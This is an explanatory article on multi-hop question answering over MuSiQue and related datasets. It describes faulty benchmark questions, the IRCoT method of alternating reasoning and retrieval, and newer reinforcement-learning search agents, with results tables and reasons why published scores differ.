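In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people label the steps that six models wrote for 240 questions from the three datasets. On MuSiQue, the larger models followed exactly the intended hops 45% to 65% of the time. Across the datasets, the most common fault was adding irrelevant hops, and models rarely left out hops when they answered correctly. This suggests that models usually write out the steps even where they could skip some. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this doesn't contradict the results of removing paragraphs.

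### Faulty questions

Some MuSiQue questions are hard because they are faulty. Tao and colleagues set aside 7 of their original 80 questions for this reason, leaving the 73 above. One asks which county borders Bancroft's county, but several do, and the reference answer gives only one. Another joins four hops into a sentence that makes no sense as a single question. The researchers checked only questions that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, so they may have missed faulty ones that three or more models answered as the reference expected.

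Bänziger and colleagues found a different problem in the annotated chains. Of the 2,066 unbranched development questions, 312 (15%) have at least one link that the supporting paragraphs do not back up, compared with 1.4% of the questions they examined in 2WikiMultihopQA. To complete these chains as annotated, a model would have to fill the gap from memory or guess.

Faults like these limit how high any model can score. In the 2022 test, the best of three people's answers to each question averaged only 88.6 F1. The three models in the 2026 audit scored within 3 points of one another on the original 790 questions, and averaged 94.9% on the 73 that remained after the faulty ones were removed. MuSiQue's original questions therefore do little to distinguish between the best current models when the paragraphs are supplied.

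## How IRCoT alternates reasoning and retrieval

MuSiQue originally gives a model the paragraphs it needs to answer each question. In the open-domain setting the model has to find them, and a multi-hop question often lacks the words that would lead to the later evidence. For example, one HotpotQA question asks "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" A search with these words finds the Wikipedia article on Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, but the article does not mention the country. The model first has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it, then search for Mack Rides, a name that does not appear in the question, to learn that the company is German.

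One-step retrieval, a single search that uses the question itself as the query, therefore tends to find evidence for the first hop and miss the rest. Khot and colleagues, the same four researchers who built MuSiQue, designed IRCoT to search again after each step. It relies on chain of thought, which is reasoning that a language model writes out step by step before its answer. The procedure is:

1. Search the text collection with the question and keep the top few paragraphs.
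2. Show the model the question, the paragraphs collected so far and its reasoning so far. Keep only the next sentence it writes.
3. If that sentence contains "answer is", or the model has reached eight steps, go to step 5.
4. Search with the new sentence, add the paragraphs it finds (up to 15 in total) and return to step 2.
5. Give the question and the collected paragraphs to a separate reader, which produces the final answer.

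In step 2 the model may write several sentences at once, but IRCoT keeps only the first. The later ones would rely on the model's memory, because it has not yet received the paragraphs that the next search will find.

The searches use BM25, a long-established keyword method that favours paragraphs sharing words with the query, especially rare words. Neither BM25 nor the rest of IRCoT needs training. Earlier systems that searched repeatedly had to be trained on large sets of questions, whereas Khot and colleagues wrote out the reasoning for only 20 questions per dataset and used up to 15 of these as examples in the prompt. Each example includes its supporting paragraphs and one to three irrelevant ones, so it resembles the results of a real search.

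The researchers chose the number of paragraphs per search (two, four, six or eight) by testing on 100 questions from each dataset. Two searches could reach the 15-paragraph limit if each returns eight paragraphs. Retrieving only two at a time allows at least seven searches, but each is more likely to miss a needed paragraph.

The loop usually ends with an answer, but GPT-3 scored higher on MuSiQue when a separate reader produced the final answer (36.5 F1) than when the researchers used the loop's own answer (31.5 F1). The reader probably does better because it sees all the paragraphs at once, whereas the loop writes its early sentences before the later paragraphs are retrieved and never revises them.

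One MuSiQue question asks for the castle in the city where the performer of the album *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. Without retrieval, GPT-3 wrote that the performer was The The, that The The was born in London, and that the castle was the Tower of London. With IRCoT, it wrote that the performer was Jane Siberry, that she was born in Toronto, and that the castle was Casa Loma. The question names the album, so the first search has a good chance of finding the performer. "Jane Siberry" and "Toronto" become available as search terms only after GPT-3 writes them in its reasoning.

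With one-step retrieval, the model tends to make errors later in the reasoning chain. Another MuSiQue question asks when the governorship ended in the city where the author of *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. After one search, GPT-3 correctly named Pope John XXIII, but then wrote that he died in Rome and answered 1870. With IRCoT, it placed his death in Vatican City and gave the right answer, 1952.

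### The original experiments

Khot and colleagues tested IRCoT on 500 questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, the answerable part of MuSiQue, and IIRC. Each IIRC question is about a passage that leaves out some of the necessary information, which the model has to find on other Wikipedia pages. The researchers used code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and several sizes of Flan-T5, an openly available model. They ran each test with three sets of examples and averaged the results.

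They also measured retrieval recall, the share of supporting paragraphs found among those retrieved. Both methods could return at most 15 paragraphs, and the researchers chose the best setting for each. The results for GPT-3 were:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1, no retrieval | 47.5 | 41.2 | 25.2 | 52.1 |
| Answer F1, one-step retrieval | 53.6 | 54.8 | 29.4 | 49.8 |
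| Answer F1, IRCoT | 60.7 | 68.0 | 36.5 | 49.9 |
| Recall gain of IRCoT over one-step retrieval, in points | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.5 | 21.2 |

On the first three datasets, IRCoT found more of the evidence than one-step retrieval did, and GPT-3's answer scores were 7 to 13 points higher. On IIRC, recall rose by 21.2 points but the answers did not improve. GPT-3 scored slightly higher there without retrieval, so the researchers suggest that it probably already contained the relevant facts. The given passage may also have helped, because GPT-3 received it in every condition.

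A second set of results supports the memory explanation. When GPT-3 answered IIRC questions directly, without writing out any reasoning, it scored 47.9 with IRCoT's paragraphs and 40.1 with those from one-step retrieval. IRCoT's paragraphs were useful, but GPT-3 scored higher (52.1) when it reasoned step by step without them. It seems to have recalled many of the facts once it wrote out the steps.

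On MuSiQue, having the reader write out its reasoning helped much less once retrieval had found the evidence. With one-step retrieval, it raised GPT-3's score from 20.4 to 29.4. With IRCoT's paragraphs, the two kinds of reader scored almost the same (36.0 and 36.5).

IRCoT also worked with smaller models. With IRCoT, a Flan-T5 model with 3 billion parameters outscored GPT-3 with one-step retrieval on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, even though GPT-3 is 58 times larger. The largest Flan-T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, gained 5.0 F1 on MuSiQue from IRCoT, though its recall there rose by only 3.5 points. The smallest, with 0.2 billion, retrieved better with IRCoT but did not answer better. IRCoT also beat one-step retrieval when the worked examples came from one of these three datasets and the test questions came from another.

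To see whether the reasoning itself improved, Sabharwal and his coauthors checked GPT-3's reasoning chains by hand for 40 questions from each dataset and counted the chains with at least one false statement. IRCoT produced half as many of these chains as one-step retrieval on HotpotQA and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA. The samples are small, and a chain with a false statement can still end in the right answer.

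### Costs and limits

IRCoT calls the language model once for every sentence of reasoning and once more for the reader, so one question can take nine calls. Each call also processes the examples and all the paragraphs collected so far. The method searches after every unfinished step, whether or not the model needs more information. Khot and colleagues suggested that future systems could decide when to search and when to keep reasoning.

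A wrong sentence also misdirects the next search, because IRCoT uses it as the query. If GPT-3 had named The The after the first search, the next search would have looked for that band, and IRCoT might never have retrieved the evidence about Toronto. The reader can recover from such a mistake if IRCoT has already collected the right paragraphs, but it cannot search for missing ones.

The MuSiQue test was also easier than searching all of Wikipedia. MuSiQue had no collection to search, so the researchers built one by pooling the paragraphs supplied with its training, development and test questions. The collection held 139,416 paragraphs, compared with more than 5 million for HotpotQA, and included every supporting paragraph. Many of the others were plausible distractors, however, because of how MuSiQue's contexts were selected.

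IRCoT's lead over rival systems is harder to interpret than its lead over one-step retrieval. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, it gave exactly the reference answer 34.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Self-Ask, which splits a question into sub-questions and sends them to Google. But Self-Ask used a different version of GPT-3, a different source of text and a different sample of questions. Decomposed Prompting, which Khot, Trivedi and Sabharwal developed with other colleagues, also splits questions up, but it allows a closer comparison because it used the same GPT-3 model and BM25 retrieval as IRCoT. It scored 30.9 F1 on MuSiQue, against 36.5 for IRCoT, but beat IRCoT on 2WikiMultihopQA by 70.8 to 68.0. The researchers suspect that 2WikiMultihopQA's questions follow a few patterns that are easy to split.

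### Models trained to search

Newer systems learn to search instead of following a fixed loop. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 system Search-R1 as the reference method for this approach. During training, the model can write a search query at any point. The program then pauses the model, inserts the search results and lets it continue until it answers. An answer that exactly matches the correct one gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that led to rewards more likely, so the model learns when to search and what to search for without anyone labelling good queries.

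In one common form of this training, the model attempts each question several times and learns from the differences in reward. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing, which can be a problem for a weak model on hard questions. Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards for training a model with only 0.8 billion parameters on MuSiQue. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, and rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words did better. Their best run raised average exact match over seven datasets from 9.2% to 35.2%.

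Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, ran IRCoT and Search-R1 with the same retrieval system over Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018. They used two open models from the Qwen family and scored the answers by exact match, the share identical to the reference after minor differences in formatting are removed. They also had a language model judge whether each answer was correct, which allows for different wording. The MuSiQue scores were:

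| | Qwen2.5-7B, exact match | Qwen2.5-7B, judged correct | Qwen3-8B, exact match | Qwen3-8B, judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, with reasoning | 5.3 | 10.2 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| One-step retrieval | 6.4 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| IRCoT | 4.8 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Search-R1 | 15.6 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 29.6 |

The Qwen2.5 comparison puts IRCoT at a disadvantage because IRCoT ran on the base version of the model, while the other methods ran on the instruction-tuned version. Park and colleagues chose this setup after finding that the instruction-tuned version did poorly with IRCoT's output format. In the fairer Qwen3 comparison, IRCoT scored well above one-step retrieval, as in the original experiments, but well below Search-R1.

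Search-R1 was trained on HotpotQA and another question dataset, while IRCoT used only worked examples. Park and colleagues also tried four versions of Search-R1 and reported the best one for each model. Training probably explains more of Search-R1's lead than choosing when to search does. Search-o1, which also lets the model choose when to search but does not train it, scored 11.3 exact match with Qwen3, slightly below IRCoT.

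A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model found that answer or remembered it. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked whether the widely used 2018 Wikipedia collection contained the supporting documents for 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Some of the evidence was missing for 3,321 of them. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once during training, and it answered 831 correctly on every attempt. Many of these rewards were probably for recall or lucky guesses, regardless of what the model had searched for.

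When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained the models, average scores on five datasets rose by 2 to 6 points. This was more than the difference between the four training methods they compared. When they removed the questions with missing evidence from the training data, the choice of collection to train on made little difference.

### Why searches still fail

Training improves the queries but does not guarantee that a search engine will return the right text. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called CARL with a method that credits each search separately, according to how much it improves the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. CARL scored 30.4 on MuSiQue, against 22.1 for their version of Search-R1. They then took 100 of its wrong answers at random, and two people sorted them by cause:

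| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search returned irrelevant text for a reasonable query | 48% |
| The model lost a fact when it summarised the search results | 16% |
| The model wrote a bad query | 14% |
| The model combined the facts wrongly | 12% |
| The model gave a wrong answer despite having the right context | 7% |
| Other | 3% |

Irrelevant results accounted for about half of the errors at every question length. Bad queries made up a larger share of errors as questions got longer, from 2 of 45 on two-hop questions to 6 of 20 on four-hop questions. This fits the problem IRCoT was meant to address, since each later query depends on what the model has already found. However, the four-hop sample is small, and the annotators initially disagreed on 13 of the 100 cases.

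CARL used BM25, as IRCoT did, and read three paragraphs per search. When Kumar and colleagues replaced BM25 with a commercial search service, without retraining it, CARL's score rose from 30.4 to 45.0. Reading five BM25 paragraphs instead of three added only 2.2 points, and reading seven added 0.4. The commercial service may also have covered more text, so better ranking may not account for the whole gain.

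Park and colleagues' results also suggest that retrieval is the main difficulty. A language model judged that Search-R1, running on Qwen3, had retrieved enough evidence for 36.0% of MuSiQue questions. The same judge accepted 29.6% of its answers, so most of the failures probably began with the search.

### Why published scores differ

These differences in setup make it unsafe to compare MuSiQue scores across papers. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, list Search-R1 at 10.3% exact match with a 3-billion-parameter model and 14.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, report 61.0% for a 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1. The lower scores come from searching 2018 Wikipedia. For the higher score, the model searched the live web, a language model judged the answers, and the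 test used only the 116 questions left after another model had removed faulty ones.

Other results show roughly how much each change can matter. Switching from exact match to a language-model judge raised Search-R1's score by 6 to 8 points in Park and colleagues' tests, and using the commercial search service added nearly 15 points to CARL's score. Even when Zhao and colleagues scored only by exact match, Search-R1's scores on MuSiQue ranged from 18 to 27, depending on the model and the format it used to request a search. Kumar and colleagues also used a looser version of exact match than usual, which accepts some longer answers that contain the reference answer.

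IRCoT's exact-match score on MuSiQue was 26.5% with GPT-3 in the original test and 12.0% with Qwen3-8B in a newer one. The original test searched a small collection that contained all the evidence, while the newer one searched a version of Wikipedia that lacks some of it, so the drop is weak evidence about which model is better at using IRCoT.

### When models need to search

Small models still need retrieval for most MuSiQue questions. Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen2.5 models five attempts at each question without tools. The 7-billion-parameter model failed all five attempts on 93% of the questions, and the 3-billion-parameter model on 96%. Larger models can answer more questions from memory. GPT-4o, for example, reached 27% exact match without any text. The 2026 models that often answered correctly with a supporting paragraph missing still had the other paragraphs, so their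 results do not show how well they would do with no text.

As models learn more facts, more datasets may come to resemble IIRC, where better retrieval did not improve GPT-3's answers. Searching every time would then often be wasteful. Kumar and colleagues looked at about 370 questions from three datasets that the 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly without tools at least once in five attempts. Search-R1 searched on 82.6% of these and answered 77.2% correctly, while CARL searched on 38.6% and answered 87.0% correctly. The systems differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the extra searches caused errors, but a model can evidently skip many searches without losing accuracy. On the MuSiQue questions, few of which it could answer from memory, CARL still averaged 3.28 tool calls, almost as many as Search-R1's 3.48.
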